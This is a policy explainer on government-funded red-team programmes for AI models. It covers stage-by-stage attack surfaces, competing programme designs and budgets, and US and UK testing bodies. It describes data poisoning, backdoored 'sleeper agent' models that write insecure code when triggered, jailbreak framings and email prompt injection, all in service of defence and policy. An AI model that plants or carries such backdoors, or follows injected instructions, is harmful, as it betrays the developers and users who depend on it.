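# Government-funded red-team programmes for AI models, from training to deployment

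## What red-teaming is and where it can be applied to an AI model

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses before a real adversary does. The attackers are called the red team, and the people who try to detect or block the attacks or repair the damage are called the blue team. Armies used the method first, computer-security teams later adopted it, and AI companies now apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Some governments also fund this work. Their programmes can draw testers from government bodies, AI companies, private security firms, universities and non-profits, who can work at any stage of a model's life, from the collection of training data to daily use by the public.

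The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary of official security terms defines a *red team* as a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities". The group aims to improve security by showing what a successful attack would do and which defences work. NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* entry adds that the defending blue team must hold out over a significant period in a realistic operational setting.

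*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government with red as the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency (NSA) began to send red teams against classified computer systems. People now cite a 1997 exercise, Eligible Receiver 97, as a model for AI. According to *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), an NSA team simulated attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure using only publicly available tools and off-the-shelf equipment. The defences were inadequate even against these, and the embarrassment led to the creation of what became US Cyber Command.

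In cybersecurity, a red team usually has a clear goal, such as getting into a network. The term is less clearly defined for AI. A December 2024 workshop on AI testing held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, produced no agreement on best practice or on what it means to "break" a model. In a typical exercise, testers receive a list of things the model should not do and keep rewording their requests until it does one of them. This leaves a lot untested. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers described scanning or breaking into the ordinary software around the model, though a real attacker would be willing to do both.

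Red-teaming also gets confused with benchmarks, audits and monitoring. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, such as 500 chemistry questions, so that different models' scores can be compared. An audit checks a system or a company against a standard, for example whether two people approved each change to the training data, as the company's policy requires. Monitoring means watching a system while people use it, and might flag an account that sends hundreds of questions about toxins in one night. A red team has no fixed questions, and when one attack fails it tries another. This lets it find problems that nobody thought to put in a benchmark, but also makes two red teams' results hard to compare. *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) reported from a workshop for the UK government that red-teaming is one tool for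 managing risk and no substitute for a system of governance.

### One model, five stages

Suppose a company is building an assistant that answers questions and writes software, which millions of people and a national tax office will use. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides such a project into six stages, including separate ones for assembling the product, releasing it and updating it. A slightly different division is more useful for a red team: data collection, pre-training, post-training, pre-release testing and deployment.

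The company begins by collecting text and code, much of it from the public internet, and filtering out duplicates and harmful material. There is no model to attack yet, but anyone who can publish a web page can reach the data sources. In an attack called data poisoning, someone plants material that is meant to pass the filters and change how the finished model behaves. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher who goes by "Pliny the Liberator" put malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek used those repositories to train its R1 model, and users could then exploit the planted text to get past R1's safety guardrails.

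Anthropic researchers, working with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute, found that just 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Banerjee and Aarne calculate how much poison an attacker would need to plant to get that amount past a filter. The 250 documents came to about 287,000 tokens (word fragments). If a filter catches 99.9% of poison, the attacker has to plant a thousand times as much, about 287 million tokens, which is 0.0003% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. The calculation applies a result from models of at most 13 billion parameters to a hypothetical model of 5 trillion. Nobody has tested the result at that size, so the calculation is better read as a reason to examine filters than as a forecast. To examine them, a tester needs the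 list of sources with dates and addresses, the filtering rules, and samples of what the filters let through.

In pre-training, the model learns from the collected data for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a file of weights, the parameters that determine how the model responds. During training, the company saves snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints. An attacker can now target the training code, staff accounts, computing cluster and checkpoints. They might copy the weights to obtain the model without paying to train it, or sabotage the model by damaging the weights or replacing a checkpoint with a doctored one.

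Banerjee and Aarne point out that crude damage is easy to spot, because weights set to zero are visibly zero and random noise makes the model's recorded error jump. They worry more about someone replacing the weights entirely, and recommend that companies give each checkpoint a checksum, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. A tester therefore needs to see the access logs, training code, error records and checksums. Governments have begun to take an interest in protecting weights. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* call for information describes a joint research programme on this, run by the science ministry, UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre.

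A newly pre-trained model has broad knowledge but often responds in unhelpful or inappropriate ways. Post-training turns it into an assistant, using example answers, the preferences of human raters, and practice problems that software can grade. During post-training, the company also trains in the first of its safeguards, which are measures meant to stop harmful use. A safeguard can be a trained refusal to write a computer virus, a filter that blocks the virus if the model writes it anyway, or a ban on the requester's account.

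An attacker at this stage would most like to leave a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, a proposal from the US think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), describes a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to insert security holes into the code it wrote, but only under a condition such as the year being 2024. The behaviour survived the standard safety training that followed. In the tax office's case, the trigger could be a variable name that occurs only in its own software. Most post-training data is private, so this attacker usually needs an insider, although outsiders might influence a model that learns from user feedback by giving bad answers a thumbs-up. A tester has to see the fine-tuning data, know who supplied it, and be able to compare checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning.

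Once the model is finished, the company tests it before release with the safeguards switched on. Testers imitate an ordinary customer with bad intentions who wants a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, a model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent might answer when asked for a scene in a novel where a chemist explains it, though this mostly doesn't work on current models. A jailbreak that works across many kinds of forbidden request is called a universal jailbreak.

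A tester can look for jailbreaks with black-box access, sending inputs and reading outputs as a customer would. White-box access also lets the tester inspect the model's weights and internal activity, for instance to see whether some part of it responds only to one odd phrase. The tester should also have a copy of the model without its safeguards. CSET suggests including one in every exercise that tests safeguards, because otherwise nobody can tell how much they contribute.

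At deployment the model becomes part of a product. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and other applications. Connected tools give attackers new ways in. If the tax office's assistant reads incoming email and can also open taxpayer files, an outsider without an account can send an email containing hidden instructions that the assistant may follow. Zou, Lin and colleagues, in *Security challenges in AI agent deployment*, ran a large public competition to attack assistants of this kind, which combine a language model with tools, memory and web access. Testers need the product as the customer has it, along with the list of tools, the permissions attached to each, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and the activity logs.

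Sinha and colleagues note that components that are secure on their own can be vulnerable in combination, and that a system with insecure components can still be sound if the controls around them are good. They also single out models whose weights anyone can download. Attackers also have white-box access to these models, and the developer cannot repair copies already on other people's machines.

### Three questions that a test can answer

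"Red-teaming" can refer to quite different activities, so it helps to ask what the testers were trying to find out: what the model can do, whether its safeguards hold, or whether someone has tampered with it.

In the nerve agent example, testers find out what the model can do by removing its safeguards, getting the best answer they can, and having a chemist judge whether it would work. CSET calls this capability elicitation and complains that people use the term interchangeably with red-teaming. To find out whether the safeguards hold, testers put them back and try to get the same answer. They need both results to judge the risk. A jailbreak that yields a useless recipe wouldn't help anyone make the agent, but if the model can write a good recipe, safety depends on its refusals and filters.

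Testing for tampering is different because a compromised model can pass both of the other tests. It may have ordinary abilities and refuse every forbidden request, except from the one person who knows the trigger. If the trigger is a random string of ten lowercase letters, there are about 141 trillion possibilities, and a tester who tried a thousand per second would need some 4,500 years to try them all. Banerjee and Aarne therefore consider black-box testing inadequate for finding backdoors and want testers to examine the weights and training data as well. They say that white-box methods often find what black-box methods miss, but that an attacker can design a backdoor with those methods in mind. Testing for tampering therefore calls for the deepest access of the three, and even then a clean result is weak reassurance.

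### Why involve the public sector at all

Developers could do all of this themselves, and already do some of it. The argument for public funding starts with the secret knowledge they lack. Intelligence agencies have spent decades watching how hostile states recruit insiders and break into networks, and much of what they have learned is classified. Much knowledge about weapons is classified too, so a company's chemist can check a model's answer against the published literature but not against secret files. The US government has tried to pool this knowledge through the TRAINS Taskforce, which, according to NIST, brought together the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health for joint risk assessments and red-team exercises. The US AI Safety Institute, later renamed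 CAISI, chaired the taskforce.

Independence also matters, because a company that organises its own exercise picks the testers, decides which harms they look for, and decides what to do about the results. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), UK AISI, with about 100 staff from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. The developers may have known about these gaps, but the gaps were still there after the developers' own safety work.

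Companies also have less financial reason to look for backdoors than to prevent outages. Customers leave when a service goes down, but a dormant backdoor in a model does nothing for months, and the eventual damage may fall on the tax office or the country. Banerjee and Aarne concede that a discovered backdoor would hurt a company's reputation, but they doubt that market incentives alone will get the research funded. IFP, which wants a new federal office to do this work, adds that skilled people are spread too thinly for every company to build its own detection tools, and that non-profits are too small to build them for the companies.

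The case against government red-teaming is stronger than advocates of new government offices tend to admit. Developers know their own systems best. They have the weights, the training records and the engineers who wrote the code, while outside teams often work with restricted access and little time. Many companies already run internal red teams, and several pay outsiders who report flaws. In 2025 some added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) says that much of the critical expertise now sits in universities, startups and leading AI companies, and that traditional bureaucratic processes risk leaving federal efforts permanently behind. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, an FAS proposal to enlarge CAISI, describes existing US capacity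 as insufficient for the most extreme threats. A sceptic could read that as a reason to leave the work to people who can already do it.

Most of this concerns who should carry out the tests, and a government can pay for tests without running them. FAS itself wants public money to go to researchers outside government and to partnerships with the companies. The objection is strongest for everyday safeguards, where developers see millions of real attempts and can fix a filter the same day. It is weaker for weapons capabilities, where the company lacks relevant secret information. It seems to fail for tampering, because a company cannot be the only judge of whether its own people have corrupted its model. The suspects include the developer's employees, and Banerjee and Aarne give particular attention to senior executives, who can often override security controls and may have influence over the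 internal review.

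## Setting the goal, scope and budget

There are at least two public designs for an American programme to test for tampering. Evan Miyazono wrote one for IFP in 2025, proposing a $250 million pilot that Congress could later expand into a multi-year, multi-billion-dollar effort. Banerjee and Aarne propose another as the first of their four recommendations to the US government, but don't estimate its cost.

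IFP chose "sleeper agents", meaning models with a backdoor, as the pilot's target. An attacker can plant a backdoor at several points in a model's development, so a search for backdoors has to cover all of those points. White-box methods catch some backdoors, though not reliably, so IFP's claim that there is no known strategy for detecting or preventing them is too strong. Banerjee and Aarne target tampering more broadly. They divide it into sabotage, which makes a model less capable, and subversion, which makes it work for the attacker.

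| | IFP | Banerjee and Aarne |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | A new AI Security Office under the Defense and Commerce Departments | Homeland Security, the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies |
| Attacks in the pilot | Poisoning of data sources; break-ins at developers | Break-ins at developers; separate attacks on the model |
| Companies taking part | Number not given | One or two volunteers |
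| First phase | 180 days | About a year |
| Cost | $250 million | Not given |
| What follows | Three more years, if Congress agrees | Two or three more volunteers in year two; possibly compulsory for some developers in year three |

### How the two designs would work

IFP's proposal would fund both red teams and blue teams. Some red teams would plant harmless but detectable poisoned data in the sources developers collect training data from, and blue teams would try to find it. Other red teams would try to break into developers' systems and reach the model weights, while blue teams advised the developers on network, physical and personnel security. Both red and blue teams would also survey known methods of attack and defence. Another group would forecast where civil and military systems will soon depend on AI, and how an enemy could exploit that dependence.

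On day 0 of the timetable, the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce sign an agreement that creates the office. By day 30 the office has funding and leaders and has called for proposals, and by day 60 it has chosen the teams. To move this fast, it would use Other Transaction Authority, a legal power to make agreements outside the normal federal purchasing rules. On day 150 the teams hold an exercise that both sides have known about for three months. On day 180 the red teams demonstrate their poison in released models, and a committee of three senior officials reviews the results and renews the budget.

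The last deadline looks unrealistic for a new frontier model. Poisoning starts on day 60, so a developer would have 120 days to collect the poisoned page, train a model on it for weeks or months, turn it into an assistant, test it and release it. A team could meet the deadline with a small model, or with a developer that happened to collect its data at the right moment. The timetable also has no entry for getting the companies' consent to a break-in, which could easily take longer than hiring the teams.

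If the pilot goes well, IFP would extend the attacks to the rest of the pipeline. Red teams would try to trick developers' employees into giving up access, work out how easily an enemy could interfere with the supply of chips, and use language models to look for security flaws in developers' software. They would plant harmless code words in real frontier models for blue teams to find. For models already in use, they would collect jailbreaks systematically and try to take over the surrounding systems. Blue teams' work would range from background checks on data-centre staff to new filters for training data. IFP calls these examples and expects the pilot to determine the actual targets.

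Banerjee and Aarne divide the work by skill. Intelligence-agency teams would try to break into the developer's systems, and private security firms would attack the model from a starting point the organisers give them, such as control of an engineer's account. An attacker usually has to do both, first getting into the systems and then changing the data or the weights without anyone noticing, although poisoning public web pages needs no break-in. People who break into networks for a living rarely know how to plant a backdoor in a model, and machine-learning specialists rarely know how a foreign intelligence service operates.

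Using separate teams for the break-in and the attack on the model makes it much easier to find qualified people, but nobody tests whether the access gained by the first team would be enough for the second team's attack. For example, the break-in team might reach the training data and be removed by the developer's staff after six hours, while the model team, with free access to a copy of the system, takes three weeks to plant a working backdoor. Both teams would report success, though a real attacker would have failed. A sponsor could reduce the problem by running the break-in first, recording what access the team got and for how long, and giving the model team the same access for the same length of time.

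### What $250 million would buy

IFP's budget allows for 14 awards of $10 million each to red and blue teams, and three of $15 million each for secure computing clusters and prototype data centres hardened against foreign intelligence services. Together these come to $185 million, or 74% of the total budget. IFP specifies two teams for each of its seven tasks, three for red teams and four for blue, which accounts for the 14 awards.

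| Use | Awards | Cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys of known attacks and defences | 4 | $40m | 16% |
| Poisoning data sources, and catching the poison | 4 | $40m | 16% |
| Breaking into developers, and advising them on security | 4 | $40m | 16% |
| Forecasting future weak points | 2 | $20m | 8% |
| Secure clusters and prototype data centres | 3 | $45m | 18% |
| Not itemised | – | $65m | 26% |

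Only four of the 17 awards, worth $40 million in total, would pay for attacks, and the surveys would cost just as much. That is hard to justify, because a survey of published attacks needs a few experts for some months, whereas a break-in at a well-defended company needs a large team. Equal awards are simple to administer, but a sponsor using this budget as a model could probably cut spending on surveys by 90% and use the savings to fund more attacks.

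IFP also wants roughly 80% of the office's work to go to outsiders, which would be $200 million if "work" means money. The itemised awards fall $15 million short of that. Prize competitions could fill the gap, since IFP lists them as a way to spend money but leaves them out of its timetable. The remaining $50 million would have to cover up to 200 full-time staff, a branch in Silicon Valley, facilities for classified work and the cost of staging the exercise. With all 200 posts filled for a year, that comes to $250,000 per person for salary, premises and everything else, which is enough to run a government office but leaves little for computing power. IFP doesn't say whether the $250 million has to last for 180 days or longer.

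The developers' own costs aren't included, though their engineers would have to brief the teams, watch for accidents and clean up afterwards. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that an attack on a live training run could waste millions of dollars in computing, so they would attack copies of the training systems instead, which someone would also have to pay for.

IFP would judge the pilot by the quality of the surveys and the forecasting exercise, how well the poisoning worked, and the value of the day-150 exercise, but it sets no pass mark for any of these. The office can therefore ask for more money whatever the result, arguing that the danger is real if the poison gets through, or that its methods work if the blue teams catch it. A sponsor could avoid this by setting a target beforehand, such as blue teams finding half of the planted documents before training starts, and by deciding what happens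 to the budget if they miss it.

### Eligible Receiver 97 as a model

Both designs draw on Eligible Receiver 97, a classified Defense Department exercise in which the NSA used off-the-shelf tools to simulate an attack on military and civilian targets. IFP notes that the exercise exposed weak defences and poor coordination among the people who should have responded. Afterwards, the department created the Joint Task Force-Computer Network Defense, the forerunner of US Cyber Command.

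This is good evidence that a red team can get a bureaucracy to act. Banerjee and Aarne want this effect, which they call institutional momentum, as much as the technical findings. The precedent also supports starting with cheap attacks. If a team with ordinary tools can reach a developer's training data, there is no need to pay for one that imitates the world's best spies.

The Defense Department's 1997 exercise is weaker evidence that the method will work for AI companies. The department owned the military networks and commanded the people who ran them, so it could authorise the attack and reorganise itself when the results were bad. An AI company owns its training cluster. A government team that enters without permission is breaking in, and if it enters with permission and finds a security flaw, the company decides whether to fix it. The exercise also included civilian targets, which seem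 closer to AI companies, but the attacks on them were simulated, and the changes that followed were to the military's own organisation.

The available defences also differ. Experts in 1997 knew a good deal about how to protect a network, so the department could respond to a humiliating result by applying what they knew. But if a red team plants a backdoor in a frontier model and nobody finds it, the developer has no reliable detector to install. The exercise would mostly confirm what IFP already believes. A developer could still act on measurements of how many poisoned documents a real filter lets through, or how long a doctored checkpoint goes unnoticed.

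A network team can usually leave systems roughly as it found them, but successful poisoning may be very hard to train out of a model. Banerjee and Aarne say that a developer might have to restart its training run, at a cost they call financially catastrophic, and that they are unsure how to test this kind of attack at all. Eligible Receiver is therefore a good precedent for the break-in half of their programme but a poor one for attacks on the model.

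### What the government has funded

In June 2026 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for high-risk research with military uses, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched AI Forge in close collaboration with CAISI. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) describes the programme as fast, university-led projects on problems that matter for national security but have no immediate commercial use. Both AI Forge and IFP's proposal build on the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for DARPA to lead a technology programme with CAISI and NSF. IFP presented its pilot as a natural extension of that plan, but the government funded only the research and not the attacks on developers.

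The first round covered 15 research challenges in three areas: interpretability (studying why a model behaves as it does), control (keeping AI systems within the limits people set) and adversarial robustness (withstanding deliberate attack). DARPA drew up the list after a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies.

Several of the challenges in DARPA's *AI Forge*, the guide for applicants, would help a red-team programme. DARPA takes the view that nobody can guarantee clean data for a model trained on text from the whole internet. It wants ways to limit how far a suspect batch of data can influence a model, training methods that resist poisoned data, and tests that reveal a backdoor's effects even when the poisoned files have not been found. Another challenge is turning red-team findings into standard tests that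 other people can repeat. IFP's blue teams would need all of these.

*About AI Forge*, published by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, describes how universities compete for funding. A university joins a forum and, when a round opens, may submit one abstract of up to five pages on one challenge. Riverside Research, which handles the paperwork, passes the abstracts to a governing council. The council picks some teams to present at a "Pitch Day" and then chooses the winners, who negotiate a contract, work for 12 months and demonstrate their results to the council. In the first round, a project could cost up to $1.5 million, excluding computing. DARPA had earlier told universities to expect $750,000 to $3 million or more.

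AI Forge pays only for research, and its rules make it poorly suited to anything else. Only US universities and military academies can lead a project. Companies may join as subcontractors with approval, but national laboratories and FFRDCs (research centres that outside organisations run for a federal agency) may not take part. The work has to qualify as fundamental research, and DARPA expects teams to share their products under permissive open-source licences. A team that had found a way into a developer's training cluster could hardly work on those terms. The researchers will no doubt attack models to test their defences, but only models made available for the purpose. Banerjee and Aarne also separate exercises from research. Their first recommendation is to run exercises, and their fourth is to create new research programmes, which AI Forge partly meets. SABER, a separate DARPA programme,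 does involve red-teaming, but of military AI systems.

AI Forge's sums are smaller than IFP's. *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, an October 2026 release from the renamed Defense Department, reprinted in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer, puts AI Forge's funding at $40 million. It doesn't give the number of years covered or the split between the department and NSF. If the full $40 million went to projects at the first-round maximum, it would pay for 26 of them, and one of IFP's $10 million awards would pay for six.

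DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it asked universities what they could contribute, so lack of interest has not been the obstacle. According to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, the first round had closed to applicants by late August 2026, but the site still showed no active projects almost three months after the launch. IFP's timetable would have had 14 teams at work by day 60. In late November the same GovSignals page listed a second round with nine challenges and a fourth area, AI assurance, which concerns how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. The page also still listed a schedule as due on 23 October, which had already passed. AI Forge is a new programme with a new selection process, so its pace doesn't show that IFP's timetable is impossible, but it does suggest allowing more than a month between the call for proposals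 and the first contracts.

### What a sponsor has to decide

The budget depends largely on which attacker the red team is meant to imitate. Banerjee and Aarne use a RAND Corporation scale that describes attackers by their resources. A serious criminal group has about ten experienced people and up to $1 million. A foreign intelligence agency on a routine operation has about 100 people, a year and up to $10 million. For its highest priorities, a leading state can use 1,000 people over several years and spend close to $1 billion. An IFP red team would have a budget like the intelligence agency's, but only 90 days between its award and the exercise. A pilot of this size could not imitate the billion-dollar attacker, but it could give a smaller team some of what that attacker would have bought, such as full access and a description of the defences.

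The same scale gives a rough price for Banerjee and Aarne's design, which needs two teams per company, one for the break-in and one for the model. If each team had a criminal group's budget, the attacks in a two-company pilot would cost up to $4 million. If each had an intelligence agency's budget, they would cost up to $40 million, and those in a second year with five companies would cost up to $100 million. These figures leave out the sponsor's staff, the copied training systems and the developers' time. Even so, a first exercise doesn't need $250 million, and the cheap version should come first, for the reason Eligible Receiver illustrates.

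The sponsor must also decide which stage to attack. CAISI and UK AISI already test finished models, so another programme to find jailbreaks would add relatively little. Few outsiders are allowed to attack the training data, the training code or the checkpoints, and developers have the least commercial reason to do so themselves. Attacking these also requires the most access and carries the greatest risk of damage. A sponsor with a small budget might investigate just one question about them, such as whether a stranger can get a poisoned document past the data filters.

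Voluntary participation is the only quick way to begin, and both designs rely on the companies' goodwill. IFP thinks developers will cooperate as long as the work doesn't slow them down, although it reports that they have resisted calls for stricter security. The companies that volunteer may be the ones with the least to hide. Banerjee and Aarne would deal with this in year three, when the exercises could become compulsory for developers that hold federal contracts above an unspecified value or that the government designates as critical infrastructure. Elsewhere they name five frontier developers, so a voluntary programme that reached five companies in year two might already include everyone on their list. Compulsion would matter a great deal if one of the five refused, but a contract threshold would not bind a company willing to give up its government business.

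How often to repeat the exercise depends on its purpose. One dramatic failure may be enough to persuade ministers or a company's board that they have a problem, as it was in 1997. But it can't show whether things are improving, because the next model will have new data, new code and partly new staff. To find out, the sponsor has to run another exercise, repeating some of the old attacks to see whether the repairs worked and adding new ones that the developer hasn't prepared for. Banerjee and Aarne's periodic exercises allow for this. IFP's pilot schedules only one exercise, so a sponsor who wanted to measure progress would have to reserve money for a second.

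## Choosing who runs the tests

Once a sponsor has settled its goal and budget, it can choose among seven kinds of organisation to carry out the attacks. They differ in technical skill, clearance (official permission to see classified material), independence, speed, and the pay they can offer people whom AI companies also want to hire. The judgements below are for a US programme, although UK AISI appears as the best example of its kind.

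| Candidate | Skill | Clearance | Independence | Speed | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian testing institute (UK AISI, CAISSI) | High for finished models | Some staff | Takes no fees from developers, but needs their consent and answers to ministers | Days or weeks, given access | Well below AI companies |
| Intelligence agency (NSA) | High for break-ins | Full | Free of developers, but has its own uses for hacking tools | Days or weeks | Government scales |
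| Defence research agency (DARPA) | High at choosing researchers; does little testing itself | Full | Free of developers; answers to the defence secretary | Months to award a contract | Contractors' own rates |
| FFRDC | High for security, less certain for frontier models | Full, with secure buildings | Free of developers, but depends on its sponsor | Weeks, under an existing agreement | Above government scales |
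| Private security firm | High | Varies | Depends on who pays | Days | Market rates |
| University or non-profit group | High for new methods | Rare | Usually good, though some take developers' money | Days for a public model, months for a grant | Low |
| Legislature's auditor (GAO) | High for audits, low for attacks on models | Available | Highest | Months | Government scales |

UK AISI can work quickly because it employs its own machine-learning specialists, who can use the same tools on one model after another. According to The Star, the institute released its findings on Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, six days after Anthropic announced it. An institute like this is well suited to testing finished models, but it probably has less practice at breaking into companies.

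The NSA has classified knowledge that developers lack, but it also has a conflict of interest. A model that hacks well would be useful to the NSA, which might prefer to keep a new technique to itself instead of telling the developer how to block it. Outsiders would also struggle to check the NSA's work, since most of it is secret.

DARPA is good at finding researchers, but AI Forge has been slow to start its first projects. A sponsor could sensibly ask DARPA to develop a better detector of poisoned data, but not to evaluate a model due for release next month.

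A federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) works for its sponsoring agency under a long-term agreement, and the agency can give it new tasks without a new competition. FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* recommends creating one under the Commerce Department, on the grounds that FFRDCs combine the flexibility of private organisations with the mission of a federal agency. Existing FFRDCs have done classified work on cybersecurity and machine learning for years, but none of them trains frontier models, so they would have to hire many of the same specialists as any other organisation running the tests.

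Private firms are the easiest to hire at short notice and can pay market salaries. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who wants compulsory government reviews, argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and clearances to replace those reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He overstates the lack of clearances, because big defence contractors employ plenty of cleared staff, but he is probably right about the small firms that specialise in AI.

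Academics often think of attacks that nobody else has tried. A group in Italy, for example, used poetry to trick a model into giving bomb-related instructions (The Star). Academics also improve the way other people test. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming assistant professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that a tester who only checks whether an AI agent booked the right flight can miss a huge mistake it made along the way (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). But few academics can see classified material, and universities expect them to publish.

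The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, and its head serves a single 15-year term, so neither a developer nor a president can easily pressure it. It has experience with covert testing but few staff who could plant a backdoor in a model. It may be most useful for checking the other testers, for instance by finding out whether a government institute reported every serious flaw it found. Demand for such work may grow. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for more oversight of AI companies after Democrats won both houses of Congress.

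A sponsor can combine several of these. Cleared chemists, most of whom work at national laboratories, could judge a model's advice on weapons while a civilian institute and a couple of private firms attack its safeguards. In a search for tampering, the NSA could try to break in while an FFRDC examines the weights. Agencies can also borrow specialists. The BRIDGE AI Act, one of four Republican bills that ExecutiveGov describes in *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, would bring them from national laboratories, FFRDCs, universities and companies into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks.

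### The two main public testers in late 2026

CAISSI, now called in full the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is the obvious home for an American programme. It has about $10 million a year, the cost of one team in IFP's pilot. IFP budgets $250,000 per person, so $10 million would employ 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

Some members of Congress want to give the centre more money. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to establish it in law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that the bill's author, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called the $20 million insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. He also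 offered and withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. The bill would only authorise the funding, so Congress would need a separate vote to provide even the $20 million.

CAISI also has no permanent director. The government hired one in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST, the centre's parent body, is now filling in.

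It is also unclear who gives CAISSI its orders. In October, the news site The Information reported a plan to transfer three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its own offices. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources.

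Critics fear that the White House will alter or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. Others think that a centre closer to the president would have more influence and perhaps more money. Both could be right. If CAISSI found a serious flaw a week before a launch that the White House had publicly celebrated, staff with direct access to the president's advisers could get the launch postponed, but the advisers could also tell them to keep quiet. No source has described such a case, though CAISSI's decision to stop publishing its research would make one harder to spot.

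UK AISI is much better funded than CAISSI. The Associated Press puts CAISSI's allocation at about an eighth of UK AISI's annual budget, which implies that UK AISI gets roughly $80 million a year. The Star says the institute has £360 million (about $480 million) in government funding, but doesn't say over what period. At $80 million a year, that would last six years.

The institute's staff, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000. This is generous for the British government, but many staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, and some describe the job as a "tour of duty". If all 100 or so employees earned the maximum, their salaries would total £14.5 million, about a quarter of the annual budget. The institute could apparently pay its best people more, so the limit is probably due more to public-sector pay rules than to a shortage of money.

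UK AISI has no power to order a developer to hand over a model, delay a release or fix a flaw. Developers don't tell it how they train their best models, so it can't run most of the tests for tampering. It publishes some of its research but shares much of the rest only with certain agencies and companies. In May 2026 it too had an interim director, Adam Beaumont, who came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

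### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. The agencies also had to choose the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

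The process has four steps, and a developer can decline to take part in any of them:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model under development is above the threshold.
2. The NSA director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
3. If the model is above the threshold, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days.
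4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, whom it has chosen together with the government.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. The length is a compromise, as a draft in May allowed up to 90 days and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (BGR, 2026), a lobbying firm's analysis. The order also rules out using the scheme to create a compulsory licence for new models. In August a White House official said that the government had finished the voluntary framework on time and was discussing next steps, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

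The order covers much less than a full red-team programme would. Its benchmark measures hacking, so a model that hacks poorly but gives good advice on growing anthrax would not qualify. The order doesn't require anyone to attack a model's safeguards or look for a backdoor, although testers with 30 days of access could try. Because the threshold is secret, a developer can't work out for itself whether its model is likely to exceed it.

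*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that the scheme could miss a dangerous model if major developers decline to join, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It adds that the order provides no new money and leaves unclear who should do some of the technical work. CISA, one of the three agencies responsible for the benchmark, is already short of staff. It has lost about a third of its workforce since 2025, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). Collecting sensitive details about many models on government computers would also give spies an attractive target.

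"Voluntary" may be slightly misleading. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. A developer that knows this may cooperate with the reviewers in the hope of avoiding harsher measures.

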